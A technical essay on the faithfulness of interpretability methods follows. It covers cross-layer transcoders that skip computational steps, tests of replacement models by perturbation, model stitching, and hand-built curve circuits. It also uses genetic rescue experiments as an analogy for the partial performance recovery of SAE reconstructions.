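A cross-layer transcoder can also skip a step entirely, as *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows. The researchers set the weights of a two-layer network by hand to compute

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d),$$

where each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is. The first layer has four neurons:

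$$\begin{aligned} e &= \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), & f &= \text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\\ g &= \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), & h &= \text{ReLU}(d-c-1). \end{aligned}$$

One of $e$ and $f$ equals 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ, and otherwise both are 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has a single neuron,

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1),$$

which equals 1 only if both pairs differ.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, with up to 32 parts in each layer. It reconstructed both layers perfectly without any second-layer parts, using eight first-layer parts as a lookup table. Four of these each detected one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer directly. The other four detected that one of the XORs was false and set the corresponding intermediate values to zero. An ordinary transcoder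 for each layer also reconstructed everything perfectly, but its second-layer parts read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the real neuron does.

The cross-layer penalty encourages such shortcuts. Ameisen and colleagues penalize each active part according to the length of the vector formed by joining all its output directions. A part that writes with equal strength to 16 layers has a vector only $\sqrt{16} = 4$ times as long as a part that writes to one layer, and their penalty also levels off as the length grows. Designs that fix the number of active parts don't penalize writing to more layers at all. Activating another part at a later layer, however, always adds to the penalty or uses up one of the allowed active parts. The sparsity constraint therefore often favors having an already active early part write the later result as well, rather than activating the part that would compute that result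 properly.

The Boolean network is an imperfect illustration of this incentive because the lookup table wasn't sparser than the true mechanism. On average, 1.25 of the network's five neurons are active per input, while the lookup table has about two active parts, the same as the ordinary transcoders that found both steps. This comparison is slightly biased against the table, because the researchers rescaled the outputs around their averages, and a substitute may then need an active part to produce what was originally a zero. The example proves that a perfect reconstruction can still miss a step, but the claim that the penalty causes this rests more on the general argument than on this example.

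### Signs of the same shortcut in language models

If cross-layer transcoders tend to move computation into early layers, their early layers should have more active parts than their later ones. The paper reports this for GPT-2, where the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active parts as the later layers. Ordinary transcoders trained jointly on the same model had similar numbers at every layer.

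The researchers traced which parts of each layer in Gemma 2 2B contributed to the model's top prediction. The contributions accumulated steadily from layer to layer with ordinary transcoders, but nearly all of them came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder. The two sets of transcoders came from different teams, so differences in training may account for some of this contrast.

The two methods can also give different explanations of the same prediction. In the text of the MIT software licence, Gemma predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The ordinary transcoders suggest that general grammar helps, since one group of parts promotes present-tense verbs and another promotes forms of "sell". The cross-layer transcoder suggests pure memorisation, and the researchers found nothing in it that corresponds to the present-tense group.

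The researchers tested the verb parts on other text. The parts were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect in a licence the researchers had invented. This is fairly good evidence that the model has a general mechanism for the form of the verb. But nobody knows the true mechanism here, and the researchers acknowledge that the cross-layer account, rather than the ordinary transcoders' account, could be right for this text.

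Ameisen and colleagues had noticed the problem in their own work. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", their model answers "Denmark". Ordinary transcoders show a chain of seven successive "Copenhagen" parts, which the cross-layer transcoder reduces to parts in layer 1. This simplification is useful if the later layers only amplify the same signal. But the ordinary transcoders also show "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" parts reinforcing each other from layer to layer, and the cross-layer transcoder does not show this. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer account is unfaithful.

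Shabalin and Piotrowski add preliminary evidence from two public cross-layer transcoders. The more a part wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* compares a cross-layer transcoder with a mechanism that other researchers had already identified. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 favours numbers above 11, and a few of its neurons do this for a wide range of starting years. Some of the transcoder's parts work similarly, but one affects the prediction only when the starting year is 11, which looks more like an entry in a table than a general comparison. However, Goodfire used only that prompt to choose which parts to study, so the selection favoured parts that respond to 11.

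### If the outputs agree everywhere

One can argue that an unfaithful account matters only if it makes wrong predictions. The natural check is then to try inputs outside the training set, such as 0.5 in the Boolean network. This is a good test, and a lookup table will often fail it. But a shortcut can also pass. Take four first-layer parts that write directly to the final answer:

$$\begin{aligned} i' ={}& \text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3) + \text{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3)\\ &+ \text{ReLU}(-a+b+c-d-3) + \text{ReLU}(-a+b-c+d-3) \end{aligned}$$

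This formula has one step where the network has two, but it gives exactly the same output whenever all the inputs are between −1 and 1. Outside that range, the outputs can differ. For example, if $a=3$, $b=-3$ and $c=d=1$, the network outputs 4 and the formula gives 6.

An intervention shows the difference. With $a=c=1$ and $b=d=-1$, the network computes $e=1$ and $g=1$, and the final answer is 1. If we set $e$ to zero between the layers, the network's answer falls to 0, but the shortcut still gives 1 because it doesn't use $e$.

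How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. The shortcut works just as well for predicting the network's answers on ordinary inputs. It would mislead someone who wants to change the network's behaviour by removing an intermediate result, or who wants to know whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or looked it up. It is also much harder to establish that outputs match everywhere for a language model than for four numbers, so the mechanisms may differ even when results on unfamiliar text are good.

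### Testing the substitute with perturbations

The local replacement model of Ameisen and colleagues matches the original's output by construction, so the match is no evidence. At each layer, a constant error term makes up the difference between the original MLP's output, $\mathbf{y}$, and the transcoder's prediction, $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} + (\mathbf{y}-\hat{\mathbf{y}}) = \mathbf{y}$$

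The full replacement model has no error terms, so its 50% match with the original's top token is real evidence.

Ameisen and colleagues also report the share of the influence on the output that they can trace back to the input words along paths with no error term. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", this share was 61% with the cross-layer transcoder and 37% with ordinary transcoders. Yet both types of transcoder accounted for about the same share of the input to each important part, 80% and 78%. The cross-layer transcoder probably scores higher mainly because its paths are shorter. If 20% is lost to error at each step, a path of two steps keeps 64% and a path of four keeps 41%. This measure can therefore favour a transcoder that skips steps.

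To test the mechanism itself, Ameisen and colleagues disturb both models and compare the consequences:

1. Build the local replacement model for a prompt, with the error terms and attention patterns held constant. Hold the attention patterns of the original model constant too.
2. Make the same change to the activations of both models at one token and one layer. The change can be a random direction, a direction to which some part responds, or the effect of altering an earlier part.
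3. Run both models onwards from there.
4. At each later layer, subtract the undisturbed activations and compare what is left.

One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent, since two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalised squared difference of $2 - 2\times0.8 = 0.4$. Over more layers the responses diverged much further, even more in size than in direction. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the local model holds constant the factors that normally rescale the residual stream.

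Larger transcoders did slightly worse on this test, although they matched the original's top token more often. A researcher who chose a transcoder by the splice alone would have picked a less faithful one.

The figure of 0.8 also needs a baseline. If the comparison uses the residual stream, both models carry the original disturbance forward regardless of what their MLPs do, so even a substitute whose MLPs didn't respond to the disturbance would have a similarity well above zero. Reporting how much a transcoder improves on that baseline would be more informative.

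In a separate experiment on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every part in the graph and measured the effect on later parts in the original model. The rank correlation between these effects and the influence shown in the graph was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both rank the pairs of parts in the same order. This is encouraging, but some of the agreement is almost guaranteed, because the direct effect of one part on another is a fixed linear calculation when attention is held constant. The informative cases are indirect effects, in which one part affects a third through a second.

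In one such case, from their addition example, they inverted the parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku that respond to the 6 in 36 + 59. The parts for a sum ending in 5 weakened, while those for its rough size stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. This supports the claim that the last digit and the rough size follow separate routes. The test is coarse, however, because the researchers usually altered whole groups of parts and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

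### Joining layers from different networks

The same difficulty arises in model stitching, a technique for comparing whole networks. Researchers take the early layers of network A and the late layers of network B, keep both fixed, and train a small stitching layer between them. If the combined network performs well, they conclude that the two networks represent the data in similar ways.

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak later used it to compare networks that had the same architecture but different training or different random starting points. *Model Stitching* extended it to layers of different shapes and found, unexpectedly, that some stitches between small image networks could reach high accuracy.

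Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that a successful stitch can mean very little. They stitched together models with very different biases. They also stitched models trained for other tasks, on other kinds of data, into classifiers of handwritten digits and photographs. Even random noise worked if it came in clusters. This works because, if each digit has its own cluster, the stitching layer only has to send each cluster to a region that the later layers already treat as that digit.

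Two networks can also rely on different evidence that occurs together in the data. Suppose one network recognises balls because they are round, another because they are red, and every ball in the data is both. A stitching layer can learn to turn "round" into "red", and the combined network will classify every image correctly. But it will also call a green ball a ball, which the second network would not. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) traces such failures to the fact that ordinary stitching ignores each network's invariances, the changes to an input that leave the network's response the same. The paper's stricter version of stitching requires the networks to be compatible in both directions, and it distinguishes models that ordinary stitching does not.

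The stitching layer may also learn part of the task. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests measuring this by stitching from a network with random weights, which serves the same purpose as the random controls for SAEs.

A splice avoids some of these problems because nothing between the substitute and the later layers is trained to make them fit together. But a transcoder is itself trained to map a layer's input to its output, so it can rely on coincidences in the data just as a stitching layer can. If every training text that mentions a princess also contains the word "she", a transcoder could use either cue and match the layer's output equally well.

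### Parts written by hand

A researcher can also build a substitute directly from an explanation, without fitting it to the network's activations. InceptionV1, an image classifier, has neurons that respond to curves at particular orientations. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) studied the network's weights to work out how it builds these curve detectors from simpler detectors for lines and edges. They then built an artificial version from scratch, using a small program to set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers. On synthetic curves of many sizes and orientations, the artificial neurons responded much as the natural ones did.

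This is good evidence that the explanation is sufficient to produce a curve detector. Synthetic curves are an easy test, though, because photographs also contain textures, colours and clutter that might affect the natural neurons. A harder test is to replace the natural neurons with the artificial ones and measure how accurately the network classifies photographs.

A hand-written replacement that passes the test should generally count as stronger evidence than a fitted one that passes, because a wrong explanation is less likely to pass when it is written by hand. A transcoder for GPT-2 with 16,384 parts has about 25 million adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them to reproduce the layer's output, whether or not the transcoder uses the same steps as the layer. A program based on a few rules about lines and edges is far less likely to match the output by accident, because if the rules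 were wrong, the resulting neurons would probably respond to the wrong shapes. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) replaced neurons' activations with values simulated from English descriptions. That test has a similar advantage, since a sentence can't hold millions of fitted numbers.

This advantage shrinks if the researchers keep revising the program until its output looks right, because they are then fitting it by hand. They can guard against this if they stop revising the program and then test it on neurons or images they didn't use while writing it.

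A handwritten part can also be unfaithful. Someone could write a curve detector from a geometry textbook without looking at InceptionV1, and it might match the natural neurons very well. It would be like the human enzyme that can replace an unrelated yeast enzyme because both carry out the same reaction. The evidence from *Curve Circuits* is stronger because the rules came from the network's own weights and describe the intermediate layers as well as the final response, so researchers can compare the natural and artificial versions layer by layer.

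Fitted substitutes usually reproduce the original more accurately than hand-written parts and cover far more of the network. They are better for estimating how much information the later layers need. A hand-written part is better for testing whether an explanation has the steps right, particularly if researchers also perturb it. For example, they could remove the detectors for horizontal lines from both versions of the curve circuit and check whether the natural and artificial curve neurons stop responding to the same curves.

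## How to read a partial recovery

A splice usually restores most of the performance that ablation removed, but rarely all of it, and the score alone doesn't show why some is still missing. Geneticists have the same problem when a restored gene repairs only part of a mutant's defect, and they have identified several causes.

### Better than the mutant, worse than the wild type

In *Systematic evaluation of C. elegans lincRNAs with CRISPR knockout mutants*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2019) deleted the sequences for 155 of the 170 RNA molecules that a nematode worm was known to make from the DNA between its protein-coding genes. Of the mutants, 23 had a defect in at least one of six traits, such as movement or number of offspring.

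The researchers then put each missing sequence back and made two comparisons. They called a rescue partial if the repaired worms differed significantly from the mutants and also from the wild type. They counted nine full rescues, seven partial ones and nine failures. (The total is 25, apparently because two mutants had two defects each.)

Both comparisons are significance tests, so whether a rescue is labeled full or partial depends on the number of animals as well as on the repair. If a gene restores 95% of a worm's lost speed, the remaining difference may well not be significant in a test on 50 worms, and the rescue would be labeled full. In a test on 5,000 worms, the difference would probably be significant and the rescue labeled partial. Splices are tested on millions of tokens, so almost any splice is significantly worse than the original network, and the size of the shortfall is much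 more informative than its existence.

Wei and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on where an RNA acts. Some RNAs affect neighbouring genes from the spot where the cell makes them, so a copy inserted elsewhere can't replace them. Others work anywhere in the cell, for instance by binding small regulatory RNAs. An RNA that does both might give a partial rescue.

### Dose, place, partners and background

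Restoring the right gene at the wrong dose can give a poor rescue. *Sensitivity to expression levels underlies differential dominance of a putative null allele* (Damrau, Colomb and Brembs, 2021) examines a fly gene, *tβh*, whose enzyme makes octopamine, a chemical that regulates nerve cells. Flies without the gene walk slowly, steer unusually straight towards a landmark and respond weakly to sugar. Flies with one working copy instead of two walk about 20% faster than wild-type flies, steer much like flies without the gene and respond to sugar about halfway between those two groups.

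A dose that suits one trait may be wrong for another. Earlier work had restored the response to sugar with an added copy of the gene on the X chromosome, which male flies express at double the rate. Damrau and colleagues tried the same method in walking tests and found no improvement, whichever tissue they targeted. Walking speed sometimes recovered when the added copy was on a different chromosome, where its output was about half as high.

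The effect of dose is simpler to see in flies that lack *caz*, whose nerve cells transport mitochondria and other cargo poorly. Ecovoiu and colleagues describe an experiment in which an added copy of *caz* fully corrected the defect at 29 °C, where the copy is very active, but only partly at 25 °C.

A gene may also be active in too few cells. When researchers supplied human *SOD1* only to the adult motor neurons of flies that lacked their own version, the flies' lifespan reached 60% of normal.

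A substitute protein may not work with the other proteins in the cell. Flies with the human gene for α-synuclein, a protein that forms clumps in Parkinson's disease, lose nerve cells that make dopamine. Human parkin prevents this loss, but the fly's own parkin doesn't, possibly because the fly protein can't interact with human α-synuclein.

Finally, other mutations in the genetic background can confound the comparison. In walking tests by Damrau and colleagues, some control flies carried the added gene without the element that switches it on, yet they no longer behaved like mutants. This is probably because the strains that were crossed carried different versions of many other genes.

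### One gene with several products

A gene can also have more than one product. Kim, Tang and Moon (2018), in *An alternatively spliced form affecting the Marked Box domain of Drosophila E2F1*, studied a gene that helps control cell division in flies. Cells make two variants of its protein, a and b, which differ by just 16 amino acids. Flies without the gene mostly die as young larvae. Kim and colleagues restored the variants separately and together, and counted survivors as a share of the number expected from the cross:

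| Restored | Third larval stage | Pupa | Almost adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Variant a | 14.4% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Variant b | 19.8% | 13.2% | 0% |
| Variant a, double dose | 23.1% | 23.1% | 0% |
| Variants a and b | 100% | 100% | 83.9% |

Two added genes produce more protein than one, so the combination could have succeeded because of the higher dose. That is unlikely, because doubling the dose of variant a raised survival to the third larval stage only to 23.1%. Kim and colleagues didn't report the same control for variant b.

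In another experiment, they deleted only the stretch of DNA specific to variant b, so that the flies' own gene still made variant a. About half of these flies became adults, whereas none did when variant a came from an added gene. The lack of variant b therefore can't fully explain the poor rescue with variant a. A partial rescue can easily have two causes, and here the added gene probably also made the protein in the wrong amounts or places, or at the wrong stages of development.

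The fly gene *baboon* makes three variants of a receptor, called A, B and C. Lee, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Linking expression and function of Drosophila type-I TGF-β receptor baboon isoforms*, built versions of the whole gene, each with a fluorescent tag in one variant. The tag turned out to disable the variant when placed in A or C, so a gene tagged in A supplied working B and C, and one tagged in C supplied working A and B.

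They put these genes into flies without *baboon* and scored survival to adulthood, where 1 is the score expected from a perfect rescue. Flies with two copies of the gene with A disabled scored 0, with no survivors among 621. Flies with two copies of the gene with C disabled also scored 0, with no survivors among 1,006. Flies with one copy of each scored 0.66, close to the 0.76 for flies with a gene in which all three variants worked.

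Some function was repaired even when the score was zero. The larvae with only A or only C disabled grew to a normal size, unlike the mutants. Those without C still had a swelling typical of a fault in that variant, but a few reached adulthood on low-sugar food, giving a score of 0.08. Counting only adults on standard food would have missed the partial recovery that two-thirds of the gene produced.

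### What a partial rescue establishes

Khanna, Rohra and Saha (2025), in *Leishmania donovani elongator protein Elp3a plays a crucial role*, studied parasites that lacked the gene *elp3a*. *Leishmania donovani* is single-celled and causes a potentially fatal disease. Without the gene, the parasites stopped multiplying at a lower density than normal and tolerated a DNA-damaging chemical unusually well. Restoring the gene partly reversed both changes. Khanna and colleagues don't know why the reversal was incomplete, but they suspect that some cells made more of the protein than others.

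They took the result as evidence that the loss of *elp3a*, rather than an accidental mutation elsewhere, had caused the changes. They did not claim to have explained the protein's role. They had tested one possible mechanism, an effect on how efficiently the cell makes other proteins, and found no sign of it.

If restoring a gene reverses only part of the change in a mutant, the result strictly shows only that the gene accounts for that part. A second mutation could have caused the rest without changing the result. Similarly, a splice that recovers 90% of the loss shows that the reconstruction supplies something the later layers use, but the cause of the remaining 10% is still open.

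### Four SAEs with the same score

*Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* (Anders and Bloom, 2024) lists several possible reasons why splicing in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstruction only partly recovers performance. Researchers may still be bad at training SAEs, or the SAE may need more active features. Some of the signal may be too dense for a sparse method, or the basic assumptions behind SAEs may be wrong. Each of these problems would call for a different remedy.

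This table illustrates how experiments can distinguish some of the causes. It assumes that the rise in loss is proportional to the squared error, that all activations have the same length, and that the score uses zero ablation. Under these assumptions, all four SAEs recover 90%. The other columns give each SAE's score after one further step.

| What is wrong with the SAE | Rescale | Refit the readout | Add back the linear error | Median token |
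|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every strength is 68% of what it should be | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Some directions are missing, with 10% of each activation's squared length | 90% | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Perfect on nine tokens in ten, zero on the tenth | 90% | 90% | 91% | 100% |
| Every activation is turned by 18 degrees | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

To rescale, the researcher multiplies every reconstruction by the same number, chosen to fit best. To refit the readout, the researcher trains a linear map that converts reconstructions back into activations as accurately as possible. The linear error is the best prediction of the SAE's error that a linear map can make from the original activation. (The second row assumes that the missing directions are at right angles to the others, and the third that the failures are unrelated to the activation's direction.)

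Each of the four SAEs gives a different pattern of results, but no single experiment distinguishes them all. Adding back the linear error repairs three of them completely, so an error that is easy to predict doesn't necessarily come from missing parts. Adding back the entire error would repair all four, so the result would be uninformative.

### Magnitudes that are too small

Shrinkage, as in the first row, is the easiest fault to fix. The length of the reconstruction is a poor measure of it, however. If an SAE misses some directions and gets the others exactly right, its reconstructions will also be too short. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, use a better measure, the factor $\gamma$ by which one should divide the reconstructions to get the smallest squared error. Its solution is

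$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{\mathbf{x}}\cdot\mathbf{x}]}.$$

$\gamma$ is 0.68 for the first SAE in the table and 1 for the second, even though the second SAE's reconstructions are about 5% shorter than the activations.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that reconstructions from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, were about 10% too short. Shrinkage could explain this, but so could SAEs that miss 19% of the squared length and reconstruct the rest perfectly, since $\sqrt{0.81} = 0.9$.

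### Information that later layers can't read

The fourth SAE in the table loses no information, but it encodes the information in a form that the later layers were not trained to use. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* proves a general version of this. Refitted linear readouts work equally well on two sets of activations whenever one set is a rotation of the other, but a network with fixed weights can fail when its input is rotated.

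The paper also shows that, in practice, an SAE can preserve readouts better without preserving the network's behaviour better. Training SAEs for GPT-2 to preserve what linear readouts can extract reduced the distortion of those readouts by about 11% at the same reconstruction error. With these SAEs spliced in, the network did no worse than with a standard SAE by average KL divergence on ordinary text, but it did worse on sentences like the one about Anna and Tom.

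If a refitted readout succeeds where the splice fails, the information probably survived, but in a form the rest of the network can't use. Success is weaker evidence when the readout could rely on something else in the text. For example, a readout trained to detect French might rely on French names even if the SAE had removed all information about grammar.

### Adding back pieces of the error

Engels and colleagues ran the experiment in the table's third column on real SAEs. They took about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, used 150,000 of them to fit a linear map from the activation to the SAE's error, and tested the map on the rest. The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. They call the predicted part linear error and the remainder nonlinear error.

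If an SAE has simply not learned some direction, the error contains that direction, and a linear map can usually find it in the activation. Engels and colleagues therefore expect unlearned parts to show up mostly as linear error. They also checked that the map wasn't mainly undoing shrinkage. Pure shrinkage would give a predicted error with a cosine similarity of 1 to the activation, and they found about 0.5. (Any piece missing from an activation points partly along it, so a value well above zero is no surprise.)

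Further tests suggested that the two kinds of error differ. New SAEs trained on the linear error left 54% of its variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear error, and the parts they learned from the linear error were about five percentage points more interpretable. These differences are small and come from the errors of one SAE.

Engels and colleagues then replaced the activations in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with the reconstruction plus one kind of error at a time. Adding either kind reduced the loss roughly in proportion to the error's size, with perhaps slightly more benefit from the linear error. The network therefore uses the nonlinear error about as much as the linear error, relative to their sizes, so researchers can't dismiss the nonlinear error as noise.

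### Are SAE errors unusually harmful?

In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that replacing activations in GPT-2's residual stream with an SAE's reconstruction raised the KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as replacing them with a random point at the same distance from the original. The effect remained after correcting the reconstruction's length, and also when replacing the activation of just one token. The result was puzzling, since it looked as if SAEs made errors in exactly the directions that matter most.

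Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, argued that the random points were a poor comparison. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, while a random step is spread evenly across all of them, so much of it lies in directions that barely affect the later layers. Instead, they took the difference between two unrelated activations and added a step of the same length in that direction.

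With this baseline, ordinary SAE reconstructions no longer looked unusually damaging. At layer 6, they did about as much damage as the matched steps. The gap varied considerably at other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim do not explain why.

The new baseline suggests that an SAE's error affects the network about as much as a typical difference of the same size between two real activations. This would be expected if the error contains ordinary pieces of the signal, which would make it easier to explain but still not harmless.

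SAEs trained end to end, on the network's output, gave a different result when Lee and Heimersheim progressively lengthened each SAE's error. The KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. For comparison, the average distance between two real activations is 82. These SAEs tend to leave large errors in directions that have little effect on the network's output, so the size of the remaining error is a poor guide to how much of the behaviour is missing.

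### Damage on particular tokens

The third SAE in the table has the same average as the others but a perfect median, so a breakdown by token shows how it differs. The survival figures for flies need the same care. When 14.4% of the flies reach the third larval stage, most have died and a few have done fairly well, so the percentage doesn't measure how fully each fly was repaired.

In Gurnee's data, the whole distribution of KL divergences shifted upwards, so the higher average did not come from just a few outliers. The divergence still varied enormously from token to token, and tokens that were hard for the SAE at one layer tended to be hard at others. Gurnee found no obvious pattern among these tokens.

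Engels and colleagues found similar consistency across SAEs of different sizes. They could predict much of the variation in a larger SAE's errors by multiplying a small SAE's error on each token by a single constant. A larger SAE therefore mostly shrinks the errors rather than moving them to other tokens. Researchers can use a small SAE to find the difficult passages, then test whether a change to the method helps on those passages.

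### Enlarging the dictionary

If the missing parts are unlearned, an SAE with more directions should find some of them. O'Neill and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all the London boroughs, but an SAE with 34 million directions had directions for only about 60% of them.

O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs for Gemma 2 on a narrower kind of text, about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained up to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs of the same size, recovered more of the loss, and left a smaller error, less of which was linear. This fits the view that much of the linear error consists of parts that a general-purpose SAE has no room for.

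The evidence doesn't support their further conclusion that an SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain needs. Some nonlinear error remained, and a rare medical concept contributes so little variance that missing it would hardly change any of these figures.

More directions also don't always add new content. Bart Bussmann and colleagues reported in 2024 that some of the parts a larger SAE gains have no counterpart in the smaller SAE, while others are narrower versions of parts the smaller one already had. Only the parts with no counterpart capture something the smaller SAE missed.

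Recovery may also stop improving as SAEs get larger. Gao and colleagues found that the error of their SAEs fell with size along a power law that levels off above zero. Engels and colleagues found a possible reason in the middle layers of Gemma 2. With about 60 active parts, larger SAEs had less linear error but about the same nonlinear error. The nonlinear error fell when the SAEs could use more active parts, so the apparent floor depends on how sparse the SAE has to be.

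Part of this floor could come from the encoder, which may choose the wrong parts or strengths even when the dictionary is good. To test that, a researcher freezes the dictionary's directions and searches for a better combination of them for each activation. Engels and colleagues found that this reduced the unexplained variance by only 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* used a similar search on much smaller SAEs with a different design, and it reduced the length of the error by 15% to 25%. The encoder's share of the error therefore differs between SAEs.

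The remainder may also contain structure that no short sum of directions can express well. Candidates include signals that are always present, quantities that a network arranges in a circle, and curved surfaces. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, urges caution about all of them. Approximating a curved surface more closely takes more directions, but this doesn't prove that the error has a floor above zero. The review also notes that researchers use "dark matter" for several different quantities, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

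Engels and colleagues suggest testing for a dense signal by giving it a separate channel alongside the SAE. If this lowers the loss much more than giving the SAE a few more active parts does, the shortfall probably came from a signal that a sparse method handles badly.

### Combining two decompositions

The fly experiments suggest another test. Two SAEs that each recover 90% might be missing different parts, as the two *baboon* constructs were. A researcher could pool their directions and choose the best combination. The control would be a single SAE with as many directions as the pool and the same number of active parts, like the double dose of one E2F1 variant. If the pool does clearly better than the control, the two SAEs had probably learned different things. If the control does as well as the pool, the SAEs needed more capacity.

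Averaging the two reconstructions would be a bad substitute for this, because it can reduce the error even when neither SAE has learned anything the other lacks. If both SAEs had learned the same directions and made independent random errors in the strengths, the average would have half the squared error of either SAE.

Engels and colleagues tried a related combination, using SAEs from different sites in the network. Attention and MLP outputs are added to the residual stream, so they used SAEs on those outputs and on the stream's earlier value to predict the error of an SAE on the new total. This explained up to about 10% of the error, and the earlier sites each explained between 4% and 14% of its nonlinear part. SAEs at neighbouring sites therefore capture some of what one SAE misses, but not most of it.

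### Why 90% recovered is not 90% understood

The recovery percentage depends on the baseline, but even a perfect baseline wouldn't make it a share of the explanation, because contributions to a working system usually aren't additive. The two E2F1 variants gave 14.4% and 19.8% survival to the third larval stage separately, and 100% together. For *baboon*, the separate values were both zero and the combined value was 0.66.

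*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* proves that SAEs can behave in the same way. Suppose that a signal $\mathbf{x} = a\mathbf{v}$ lies along one direction $\mathbf{v}$, with $a$ positive. An SAE can represent it with two parts,

$$\mathbf{d}_\pm = \cos\theta\,\mathbf{v} \pm \sin\theta\,\mathbf{u},$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ is at right angles to $\mathbf{v}$. If both parts have the strength $a/(2\cos\theta)$, their sideways components cancel and the reconstruction is perfect. Without either part, the squared error is $a^2$. Without just one, it is $a^2/(4\cos^2\theta)$, which for an angle of 80 degrees is about $8.3a^2$. Removing one part does eight times as much damage as removing both, so it makes no sense to credit each part with half of the recovery.

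A second SAE could use a different sideways direction $\mathbf{u}'$ at the same angle. Its reconstruction would also be perfect, and none of its parts would have a cosine similarity above 0.03 with any part of the first. At most one of these SAEs can have the network's own parts, even though both recover 100%.

Real SAEs also reach a good score before their parts become consistent across training runs. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* followed SAEs for a small network that does arithmetic modulo 113. By the 20th pass through the training data, the reconstruction error had levelled off, but SAEs from different random starting points were no more similar than sets of random directions. Their similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 passes and reached 0.73, or 2.44 times the value for random directions. Someone who stopped training when the error levelled off would have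 interpreted parts that another run wouldn't have found.

Even a full list of stable parts would leave out how the network combines them. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) assembled artificial activations from SAE parts. They moved a real activation step by step towards a target and recorded when the network's final activations changed most sharply. This took 41 steps on average when the target was another real activation, and 52 when it was a random point with the same overall statistics. It took 50 steps when the target was an artificial activation whose parts were active about as often as the real ones, and 43 when the angles between the parts were matched as well.

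Small disturbances to real activations have little effect on the final layer. In a second experiment, small disturbances to the artificial ones still had a larger effect, even with the angles matched. The SAE's reconstruction error explained very little of the difference. GPT-2's own activations evidently combine these parts in ways that the researchers' rules did not capture.
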